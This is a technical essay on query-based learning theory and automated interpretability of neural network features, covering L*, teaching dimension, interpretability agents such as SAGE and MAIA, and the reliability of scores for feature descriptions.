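A researcher who can run any text through a network doesn't have to wait for a random sample to contain the right one. In the six-rule example, all the rules predict that the feature fires on *can't*. The best word to try next is one that divides the rules evenly, and *won't* does. R4 (ends in lower-case "n't"), R5 (any negated verb) and R6 (any word) predict that the feature fires on it. R1 (exactly "can't"), R2 ("can't" in any case) and R3 (starts with lower-case "can") predict that it doesn't. Either result eliminates three rules. Trying *CAN'T* next, and then *can* if necessary, always identifies the rule:

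| Fires on *won't*? | Fires on *CAN'T*? | Fires on *can*? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | R1 |
| no | no | yes | R3 |
| no | yes | not needed | R2 |
| yes | no | not needed | R4 |
| yes | yes | no | R5 |
| yes | yes | yes | R6 |

No strategy can guarantee this with two words, because two yes-or-no results have only four combinations and there are six rules. In general, telling $N$ programs apart takes at least $\log_2 N$ membership queries. For all programs of at most 100 bits, that is at least 101 queries, compared with the 731 random examples that guaranteed only 90% accuracy. But 101 queries are enough only if some input splits the surviving programs in half at every step.

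### Teaching dimension

Now suppose a helpful teacher already knows the rule and chooses examples to show a learner, who has seen only *can't*. These are the smallest sets that leave a single rule:

| Rule | Further examples |
|---|---|
| R1 | *CAN'T* (no), *can* (no), *won't* (no) |
| R2 | *CAN'T* (yes), *won't* (no) |
| R3 | *can* (yes), *table* (no) |
| R4 | *won't* (yes), *CAN'T* (no) |
| R5 | *cannot* (yes), *can* (no) |
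| R6 | *table* (yes) |

R1, the narrowest rule, is the hardest to confirm because it takes three test words, one to rule out each of R2, R3 and R4. Only *CAN'T* separates R1 from R2, only *cannot* or *can* separates it from R3, and only *won't* or *don't* separates it from R4.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied how many examples such a teacher needs. The teaching dimension of a program is the size of the smallest set of examples that fits it and no other program in the language. The teaching dimension of the whole language is the largest of these numbers:

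$$\text{TD}(L) = \max_{p \in L} \; \min \{\, |S| : p \text{ is the only program in } L \text{ consistent with } S \,\}$$

The teaching dimension of the six rules is three. A learner who identifies R1 by membership queries must collect examples that rule out every other rule, so the teaching dimension is also a lower bound on the number of queries needed in the worst case.

A learner that chooses its own examples may need far more of them than one with a teacher. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) considers a language in which each program matches exactly one string of $n$ binary digits. A teacher can show the learner that string, so the teaching dimension is one. Without a teacher, the learner has to guess strings, and each wrong guess eliminates only one program. In the worst case it needs $2^n - 1$ queries, which is more than a million for strings of 20 digits.

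### Two loops for finding useful inputs

Program synthesizers often find informative inputs through counterexample-guided synthesis, which repeats three steps:

1. Propose a program that fits all the examples so far.
2. Search for an input on which the program is wrong.
3. Add that input to the examples and return to the first step.

Suppose the true rule is R1 and the first proposal is R5. *Won't* is a counterexample, and it also eliminates R4 and R6. If the next proposals are R3 and R2, the counterexamples *can* and *CAN'T* eliminate them in turn, leaving R1. The loop stops when the search finds no more counterexamples, so the result may be wrong if the search misses one.

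Another version of the loop compares the surviving programs with each other. It looks for a distinguishing input, one on which two programs disagree, and runs it through the network. The loop then discards whichever programs predicted the feature's activation incorrectly, which will be at least one of the two. It stops when no two remaining programs disagree on any input.

A computer can find an input that distinguishes two regexes without running the network. For example, the shortest string that `.*n't` matches and `can't` doesn't is "n't". People rarely write that as a separate word, so a researcher who cares about ordinary text should restrict the search to real words. For English labels, a language model has to generate the input, and it may miss one that distinguishes them.

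Distinguishing inputs can't show that every program in the language is wrong, because finding one requires at least two surviving programs whose predictions differ. Suppose a feature fires on *can't*, *won't* and *can* but on none of the other words. No rule fits, but after the first two words, testing *CAN'T* would leave only R4, and the loop would stop before trying *can*. Finding the error would require searching for inputs on which R4 fails.

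Angluin calls proposing a program and receiving a counterexample an equivalence query. A counterexample can be more informative than a yes or no because it also identifies an input where the proposal fails. If each proposal follows the majority vote of the surviving programs on every input, any counterexample contradicts at least half of them. For the six rules, the first majority vote predicts a firing only on *can't*, as R1 does. Two counterexamples are always enough to identify the rule, compared with three membership queries. But Angluin notes that listing all the surviving programs is infeasible for most languages.

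### Making near misses

The three examples that teach R1 are all near misses. Each changes one property of *can't*: its capitalisation, its first letters or its ending. Software can make near misses like these from any pattern with separate parts.

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Regex Synthesis with Complex Structures*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) paired each regex in a dataset with six strings it matches and six it doesn't. Random non-matching strings are usually too obviously wrong to be useful, so the team altered one part of the correct regex so that the new version matched none of the same strings, then drew a string from the new version. For the pattern "one or two digits, a dot, one or two digits", changing the first part to three digits could give "123.4", and changing the dot to a comma could give "12,4".

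One well-chosen string can show which meaning of an ambiguous description is intended. Ye and colleagues give the example "The sequence starts with a letter followed by 2 numbers", which could mean either that the whole string is a letter and two digits or that more characters may follow. The string "a123" fits only the looser reading, so labelling it negative shows that the stricter one is intended. About a fifth of the descriptions the team checked by hand were ambiguous.

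The same method works for the date rule, "a number after a month". Changing one condition at a time gives "March rain", which has no number; "Room 12", which has no month; and "March the 12", in which the two aren't adjacent. Running the network on these inputs shows whether they are real near misses. If the feature fires on "March the 12", the adjacency condition is wrong.

Near misses are inputs that fall just outside a description, so they can only show that the description is too narrow. To find out whether it is too broad, a researcher needs to test varied inputs that fit it. For example, if a feature fires only on *can't*, the description "ends in *n't*" is too broad, and a researcher could discover this by testing *won't* and *don't*.

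### Learning automata with queries

Choosing inputs can also make computing a program much faster. Finding the smallest deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that fits a given set of strings is NP-hard. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, finds it in a reasonable time using membership and equivalence queries. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present the algorithm with two lists of strings. Each access string leads to a different state of the automaton. Test strings are endings that distinguish these states. If adding the same ending to two access strings produces one string that the automaton accepts and one that it rejects, the two access strings must lead to different states.

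In the $a^*b$ example, both lists at first contain only the empty string. L* queries the empty string, *a* and *b*, and only *b* matches, so *b* must lead to a new state. Neither *ba* nor *bb* matches, so for now L* treats both as leading back to the start. The resulting two-state automaton is wrong because it also accepts *bab*.

Suppose an equivalence query returns *bab* as the counterexample. L* looks for the point in the string where the automaton went wrong. It had treated *ba* as equivalent to the empty string, but adding *b* to the empty string gives a match and adding *b* to *ba* doesn't. So *ba* becomes an access string and *b* a test string:

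| Access string | Matches as it stands | Matches with *b* added |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | yes |
| *b* | yes | no |
| *ba* | no | no |

The three rows differ, so there are three states. The row for every one-letter extension of an access string matches one of these three, which determines all the moves between states. The next equivalence query confirms the automaton. L* needed labels for only 11 strings, including the counterexample.

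If the smallest automaton has $m$ states, the alphabet has $k$ letters and the longest counterexample has $n$ characters, L* needs at most $m$ equivalence queries and

$$m \log_2 n + m^2(1 + k)$$

membership queries. For ten states, three letters and counterexamples of up to 16 characters, the limit is 440.

Queries also help with polysemantic features. Rules such as "$A$ and $B$, or $C$ and $D$" are hard to find from given examples, but Angluin reports an efficient algorithm that uses both kinds of query. A simpler algorithm works when each fact can only help the feature fire. It starts with an activating text in which, for example, $A$, $B$, $E$ and $F$ hold, and removes one fact at a time. The feature stops firing if either $A$ or $B$ is removed but still fires without $E$ or $F$, so "$A$ and $B$" is one alternative. An equivalence query then returns a text that this alternative doesn't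 explain, and the process repeats. With two alternatives and 30 facts, the algorithm needs at most three equivalence queries and 60 membership queries.

Neuron to Graph's masking step, which hides one token at a time, is a rough version of this procedure. But it isn't always possible to edit a single fact. Angluin gives the example of X-rays of possible tumours, where it may be hard for a learning system to create an image with exactly the properties needed for a test. Removing the sarcasm from a sentence without changing anything else would be similarly difficult.

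### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applied L* to trained networks. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. The networks in the study accepted or rejected each string after reading it, which makes each network equivalent to a feature with a threshold. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries have no such simple method, because nobody can compare an automaton with a network on infinitely many strings.

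The team built a second approximation of the network and compared it with the automaton from L*. This approximation divides the network's possible states into regions and treats each region as one state of an automaton. When the two automata disagree on a string, the network's output on that string determines which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the approximation is wrong, the method splits one of its regions and continues. The two automata may eventually agree while both still differ from the network, so agreement doesn't prove that the L* automaton is correct.

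For seven standard test languages, the method found the right automaton in under two seconds each. A harder test used networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, mixed with letters. No finite automaton can recognise these at every depth of nesting, but larger automata can handle greater depths. Weiss and colleagues compared their method with random sampling as the source of counterexamples, with a limit of 400 seconds:

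| Network | Method | Agreement with the network on its training strings | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Regions | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Regions | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Random strings almost never contain deeply nested, balanced parentheses, so they rarely show that an automaton fails at greater depths.

The search also exposed errors in networks that had looked perfect. One network had correctly classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses. Within a few seconds, the method found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling ran for 400 seconds and found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start. But the method couldn't describe this network. The largest automaton it extracted had 134 states and classified the training strings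 with close to chance accuracy. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

L* could use a feature of a language model as the teacher, but the region method would need changes. That method relies on the recurrent network's state containing all the information the network retains about the string so far. A transformer instead attends to all the earlier tokens, so the amount of stored information it uses grows with the text. L* also assumes that every label is correct and that the program is an automaton. A feature with stray activations near the threshold violates both assumptions.

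### Random tests instead of an equivalence query

Angluin describes a substitute for equivalence queries that works with any network. The learner tests each proposed program on random inputs and treats the first mistake as a counterexample. If the program makes no mistakes, the learner accepts it.

The number of tests must rise with each proposal, because every proposal is another chance for a bad program to pass by luck. A program that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs passes $q$ random tests with probability below $e^{-\varepsilon q}$. To keep the total risk below $\delta$, the learner can allow a risk of $\delta/2$ for the first proposal, $\delta/4$ for the second, and so on. The $i$-th proposal then needs

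$$q_i \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta) + i \ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first three proposals need 37, 44 and 51. As with any test on fresh data, the size of the description language doesn't matter.

Rare features are again difficult. If a feature fires on one input in 1,000 and the error rate must stay below a tenth of that, the first proposal alone needs about 37,000 random tests. A program can pass them all and still be wrong on inputs that random sampling almost never produces, such as the deeply nested parentheses.

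### Combination locks

Membership queries can also be uninformative. Ron and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, explain an argument that Angluin published in 1981, based on automata that work like combination locks. Such an automaton accepts only after reading one particular sequence of symbols and gives the same negative result for every other sequence. A learner gets almost no information from each failure, so finding the combination can take exponentially many attempts.

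Suppose a feature fires only on one exact ten-token phrase, and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are about $10^{47}$ possible phrases, so neither random nor chosen tests are likely to include the right one unless the researcher has a clue. According to Ron and Rubinfeld, no efficient learner can distinguish a combination lock from an automaton that never accepts anything. Many negative results are therefore only weak evidence that a feature has no hidden trigger.

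The two researchers also show that a learner can identify an automaton without counterexamples if the automaton's cover time is reasonably small. The cover time is the number of random steps needed to have at least an even chance of visiting every state, from any starting state. But the learner has to know an upper limit on the cover time in advance, and nobody has such a limit for a feature of a language model.

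Most explainers start with texts that activate the feature, so they can change one token at a time and see which changes stop it firing. They are more likely to miss a trigger when a polysemantic feature has a second, rare one that doesn't appear in the probing dataset, because editing texts that contain the common trigger is unlikely to produce the rare one. Activation strengths may help if part of a trigger produces a weak activation, because a search can then move towards stronger ones, but they don't help if the feature stays at zero until the whole trigger is present.

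### Learning from contrasting pairs

A single near miss can replace many ordinary queries if the learner knows how close it is. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) studies learners who choose an input and receive both its label and a contrasting input with the opposite label. In one model, the contrasting input is the nearest one. Suppose a feature fires on every number up to some unknown limit between 0 and 1. Each ordinary query can halve the range of possible limits. The nearest contrasting example lies exactly at the limit, so one query reveals it. In the weaker proximity model, the number of queries grows at the same rate as without contrasting examples.

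Exact nearest examples are unrealistic, as Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, point out. In their model, the contrasting example may miss the ideal one by up to $f(d)$, where $d$ is the distance from the chosen input to the boundary between firing and not firing. If the possible limits span a range of length $r$, the best query reduces it to at most

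$$\tilde f(r) = f(x), \quad \text{where } x + f(x) = r/2.$$

The benefit depends on how quickly the contrasting examples improve near the boundary. If $f(d) = d^2$, three queries reduce the range from 1 to 0.134, then 0.0040, then 0.0000039. Halving would take 18 queries to get that far. If $f(d) = d$, each query divides the range by four instead of two, so the learner needs half as many queries.

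These results concern numerical boundaries, and text has no obvious measure of distance. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* warns that a measure suited to one set of rules can mislead after a slight change in how the rules are represented. For example, among the seven words, *CAN'T* and *table* each differ from *can't* by four characters, but if the feature follows R1, *CAN'T* eliminates three rules and *table* only one. Counting characters also puts *won't* and *can* closer to *can't* than *CAN'T* is, whereas a measure that ignores capitals would put *CAN'T* at distance zero and make it the nearest contrast.

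### Agents that run their own experiments

Since 2024, researchers have given language models the tools to carry out these loops themselves. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that studies neurons in image models. It writes Python programs that find the images a neuron responds to most strongly, generate new images and edit existing ones. For example, it can put antelope horns on a picture of a horse, or compare a bow tie on a pet with one on a child.

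The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three models. Another language model used MAIA's descriptions to write prompts for images that should activate each neuron and images that should not. The descriptions predicted the activations better than those of MILAN, an earlier system that used only existing images, and were often as good as those of human experts using the same tools. But people still had to stop MAIA from favouring evidence for its own hypothesis or drawing conclusions from too few images. To reduce the first problem, MAIA could have the images described by a fresh copy of the language model that had no record of the earlier experiments.

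Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a similar agent for sparse-autoencoder features in language models. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right, and software measures the activation. There are four possible outcomes:

- Accept the hypothesis, if the text activates the feature as predicted.
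- Reject it, if repeated tests fail.
- Refine it, if the results partly match.
- Keep it and write a different test, if the result contradicts it.

When every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or the agent runs out of turns, GPT-5 combines the accepted ones into a final description. If several unrelated hypotheses survive, the description lists them all, which suits polysemantic features.

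The last outcome on the list gives a hypothesis another chance after it fails a test, whereas counterexample-guided synthesis would discard or change it after one failure. Another chance is reasonable when the test text may have been badly written, but it can also delay the rejection of a wrong hypothesis. The evidence for each hypothesis is also limited, because GPT-5's instructions for reviewing the results allow it to request at most two or three more tests per hypothesis, with sentences of three to ten words.

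### The "n't" feature

One of SAGE's examples closely resembles the six-rule problem. Neuronpedia, a public database of features and their descriptions, described feature 24625 in layer 23 of the model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't", which is roughly R4. SAGE tried *won't* and *don't*, and neither activated the feature. It finally described the feature as a detector for the ending of *can't*.

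Of the six rules in the table, only R1, R2 and R3 fit the result for *won't*. The result for *don't* doesn't narrow them further, because every rule makes the same prediction for both words. *CAN'T* would have been a better second test, since it separates R2 from R1 and R3. According to SAGE's description, the feature also tolerates variations in spelling and punctuation, but it is unclear whether these include capitals.

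Another feature responds to code that stops parts of a program from interfering with each other, including commands with "lock" in their names. The original label mentioned locks in programming but didn't define the limits of what activates the feature. SAGE tested the near miss "He turned the lock on the door", which didn't activate it, and the final description excludes such everyday uses of the word.

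### SAGE's scores

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-shot descriptions from Neuronpedia, also written by GPT-5. They chose ten features at random from each of four layers in three models, 120 in total. Generative accuracy is the share of newly written sentences that activate the feature to at least half of its highest activation in the original ten texts. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between simulated and true activations on held-out texts. Averaging the four layers of each model gives:

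| Model | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The large gain in generative accuracy is partly expected, because SAGE selects hypotheses by writing texts and checking whether they activate the feature. Like clarity, this measure favours narrow descriptions. For example, if a feature fired on every "n't" word, the label "can't" would still score well.

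Predictive accuracy is a fairer test, since it uses natural text and should penalize descriptions that are too narrow. SAGE's gains are much smaller on this measure. They averaged 0.02 in Qwen3-4B, and both methods scored 0.65 in that model's layer 11. With only ten features per layer, differences this small could easily be due to which features the team chose. SAGE also used many calls to GPT-5 per feature, so part of its advantage may come from having more attempts. Giving the one-shot method several attempts and keeping the best would show how much the experiments themselves contribute.

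### Refined descriptions and chance

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* reports a larger experiment with an agent called InterpAgent. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It runs them through the model and scores the hypothesis on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two groups. It then revises the hypothesis to improve its weakest scores. This makes a description about 30 times as expensive, but it still costs only 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini.

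For each feature, the experiment compared a one-shot description with the descriptions produced by up to four rounds of refinement, using their average rank on the seven measures. A refined description ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper concludes that refinement consistently outperforms the one-shot baseline.

These figures look less impressive once the number of candidates is taken into account. If five descriptions are equally good and luck decides which comes first, each wins 20% of the time, so one of the four refined descriptions wins 80% of the time. The full results list four refined candidates in every run:

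| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

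With Gemini, the one-shot description was the best almost exactly as often as expected by chance. With Claude, it was the best for 10 of 60 features, compared with 12 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, it was the best far more often than the description from any single round of refinement, which suggests that refinement usually made the description worse.

The 80% benchmark is approximate. The loop could stop early, leaving fewer refined candidates, and the one-shot description would then win more often by chance. It would also win more often if the refined descriptions were nearly identical, because they would behave more like a single candidate. With four exact copies, each side would win about half the time by chance. So the results don't rule out a real improvement with Gemini or Claude, but the win rates alone can't establish one.

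For some features the improvement is obvious. The one-shot label for one feature described knowledge and understanding of technology but missed that the activating texts were in informal French. All four refined descriptions mentioned French. But scores from tests on a few texts can be noisy. Two of the four descriptions used almost the same words to describe informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. In the test of one, the texts that should activate the feature did so much more strongly than the controls (an effect size of 2.53), while in the test of the other, the controls had the higher average activation (−0.72).

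A fairer comparison would test only the final refined description against the one-shot label, using the same new texts for both. Each would then win half the time by chance, and neither could benefit from easier tests.

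## Testing whether a program matches the feature

Testing two descriptions on the same new texts makes the comparison fair, but both can score well and still be wrong if the texts are too easy. Suppose a feature fires on the word "bank" only in passages about rivers, and an explainer labels it "the word *bank*". If one use in ten is about rivers, nine out of ten firings predicted from the label on ordinary text will be wrong. The label could still be almost 100% accurate on a balanced detection test, because "bank" is rare and may not appear in 100 random non-activating excerpts.

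### Harder non-activating texts

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random non-activating texts can't show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in some contexts, because most features fire on less than 0.1% of their dataset. They propose taking near misses from texts that activate a similar feature. Each SAE feature has a decoder direction, the list of numbers it adds to the rebuilt activations when it fires, and features with similar directions often respond to related things. For the river feature, a neighbour might fire on "bank" in financial news. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant share of descriptions were too imprecise to separate a feature from such neighbours.

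*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses near misses of this kind. It tests each description on up to 50 activating texts, first against 50 random inactive texts and then against up to 50 inactive texts on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. It makes sense to keep the two results separate because near misses are far more common in the second test than in ordinary text, so a poor result there shows where a description fails but not how often that would matter in practice.

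### Weak activations

The choice of activating texts matters too. Paulo and colleagues described the same features twice, once from the strongest activations and once from the whole range:

| Feature | Texts shown | Description, in brief | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Strongest | Something that separates or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffers | Whole range | Buffers and cushions, also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
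| Food | Strongest | Food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions and articles | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The buffer feature also fires on the name of a television character, but its strongest activations don't show this. The explainer was given only those activations, and its narrow description lost points only because the test texts covered the whole range. The description would have scored well on test texts from the top of the range. For the food feature, the weaker activations only confused the explainer, so neither way of sampling is always better.

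### Scores that change with the sample

A feature's score may also depend on which texts happened to be in the sample. Van der Ben and colleagues scored features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, values below 0.5 count as poor, and an estimate can fall slightly below zero. These are the results for SAE features of Pythia-160M, a small language model:

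| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Some of the change in scores between sources may be genuine, since a feature can respond to one thing in encyclopedia articles and another in computer code. That doesn't explain changes between draws from the same source. For simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. This wasn't visible in averages over many features, with mean detection scores staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four sources. It wasn't visible in the descriptions either, which remained similar even when their scores differed widely. A high score from a single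 draw is therefore weak evidence about any particular feature.

### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores fall when they make a correct description worse. Their Missing Labels Test randomly removes about half of the inputs that the description matches, which imitates a description that is too narrow. Their Extra Labels Test adds random inputs to the matching set until it is about twice as large, which imitates a description that is too broad. A score passes if it drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. This must hold both for real neurons and in calculations for ideal ones.

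The arithmetic for an ideal neuron explains why many scores fail. Let the neuron fire on a share $q$ of inputs, and let the description match exactly those. Removing half the labels lowers accuracy by $q/2$. Doubling them lowers balanced accuracy by

$$\frac{q}{2(1-q)}.$$

If $q = 0.001$, both drops are about 0.0005, too small to count. In either test, F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and IoU from 1 to 0.5, however rare the firings are.

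The next table shows how often each score dropped on real neurons from vision and language models:

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
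| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Of the 18 scores in the study, only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Detection usually uses balanced accuracy or AUC, and both fail on descriptions that are too broad, such as "the word *bank*". Clarity is a rescaled inverse AUC, which fails on descriptions that are too narrow.

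Correlation passes on a random sample but fails on a top-and-random sample, in which half the inputs come from the neuron's strongest activations. OpenAI used top-and-random samples to compute its original simulation scores. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 for explanations that had scored very highly.

Choosing F1 doesn't solve the problem by itself, because on a balanced sample it would also be close to 1 for "the word *bank*".

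Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best with 0.88, F1 and IoU got 0.81, and recall got 0.67. Precision got 0.80 despite failing the Missing Labels Test, so passing both tests gives little advantage when no rival description is a narrower version of the correct one.

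### When the evaluator resembles the explainer

A vague label such as "pizza and related food items" can score well if the evaluator and the explainer interpret it the same way, which is more likely when both are copies of the same model. Human readers may still interpret it differently.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reduces this risk by having two models from different companies, Qwen and Mistral, test each other's descriptions. The models may still share biases because they learned from similar text. Measuring activations limits the effect of those biases, since a text doesn't activate a feature just because both models predict it will. Researchers lose this protection when they judge a description by how plausible it sounds, or by whether another model would have written the same one.

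### Functions with known answers

For a real feature, nobody has the correct program to compare with. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by testing explainers on more than 2,000 functions built from known rules. Some functions calculate with numbers, some edit strings, and others imitate neurons by having a language model follow a hidden instruction such as "respond to words about road transport". Many have a complication. For example, one function returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America.

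The explainer was an agent that could run a function on any input it chose. The best one, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its success rates varied greatly with the task and the test:

| Functions | Form of the answer | Agent alone | Fixed examples, no experiments | Agent starting from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 0.33 | | |
| Strings | Code | 0.23 | | |
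| Strings | Words | 0.82 | | |
| Concepts | Words | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relations | Words | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The two rows for strings cover the same functions. The researchers checked the code by running it on ten strings and comparing its outputs exactly with the function's. They checked the written descriptions by giving a judge model each description with three input-output pairs and asking which pair came from the function. The other two pairs came from different functions, so a rough description was often enough. The descriptions scored 0.82 and the code 0.23, probably mostly because the descriptions had an easier test, although writing correct code is also harder than describing a rule.

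The agent often missed small exceptions. It also tended to begin by testing common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which are no help in identifying a function that responds to arachnids. Giving it ten words to start with, two of them relevant, raised its success on concepts from 0.56 to 0.89. Explainers for real features usually have this advantage, because they start from activating texts.

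GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the 48% is weak evidence of what current agents can do. Newer agents, though, may already know the published answers they are tested against. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studied an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that analyses the parts of circuits. Its conclusions seemed to agree with those of human researchers, but the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial cues without relying on experiments. FIND's functions are public too, but a program generates them, so researchers can produce new ones that no model has seen.

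Researchers can also use known answers to test the SAE instead of the explainer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a synthetic model with 16,384 known features and checks whether each SAE unit fires when its closest true feature does. A unit that mixes or distorts the true features may have no simple description, however good the explainer is.

### Features without a short program

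A low score can mean that the explainer wrote a bad program or that no short program would fit. Polysemantic features are the most familiar example of the second case. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes one in an SAE with about 4,000 units that fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. A label that mentions only mathematics is too narrow, and "things that transform" is too broad because it also covers caterpillars, so the accurate program has to list the separate meanings.

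*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows for features with more than one meaning by giving each feature a set of descriptions instead of one. Another option is to change the features themselves. In an SAE with 131,072 units, Peng and colleagues found separate features for the Transformers franchise and for electrical transformers, each of which is easy to describe.

Feature absorption leaves arbitrary exceptions in what a feature fires on. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a feature for a broad concept stops firing on part of that concept because a more specific feature fires there instead. Training penalises every active feature, so using one incurs a smaller penalty than using both. Kim and colleagues report a feature that fires on words that start with "sta", including "station", "static"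 and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activates a different feature.

A program with one exception is still short, such as "starts with 'sta' and isn't 'state'". Each further exception makes it longer, and none can be inferred from the others, so even a good explainer has to be shown each one. The exceptions may also reflect the SAE more than the language model. Peng and colleagues tracked how well SAEs of increasing size captured the prefix "a". The match got worse as more specific features appeared, then improved in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per input as the largest one, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features had caused it.

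Graded features pose a different difficulty, because reducing their activations to yes-or-no labels discards information. Suppose a feature's activation rises steadily with the number of items in a list. The best yes-or-no rule is "more than three items" at one threshold and "more than six" at another. Both rules may predict perfectly without showing that activation keeps rising with the number of items. A short program that returns a number would describe the feature fully. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this kind of information loss may be why correlation beat F1 on the neurons with known functions.

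### Feature sensitivity

Researchers can test a feature without describing it, to separate faults in the feature from faults in its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 activating excerpts for each feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Low sensitivity means that a natural description of the excerpts will have low precision, because it will also cover texts that don't activate the feature.

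The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 were common enough to study and still fired on shortened versions of their own excerpts. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the usual description scores (0.24). Among the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

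With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 low scores could be due to chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still score 0.5 or below. Almost none would score 0.2 or below, so chance doesn't explain the 23 that did.

The new texts might have been poor imitations. To check, the team showed people 62 that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating excerpts and texts written for other features. People rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the activating excerpts, compared with 83% of the real ones, so the language model had evidently written good imitations. But a person comparing short excerpts could overlook an exact condition, such as a missing "state" among the "sta" words. Low sensitivity therefore shows that the obvious description is wrong, but a less obvious short program might still fit.

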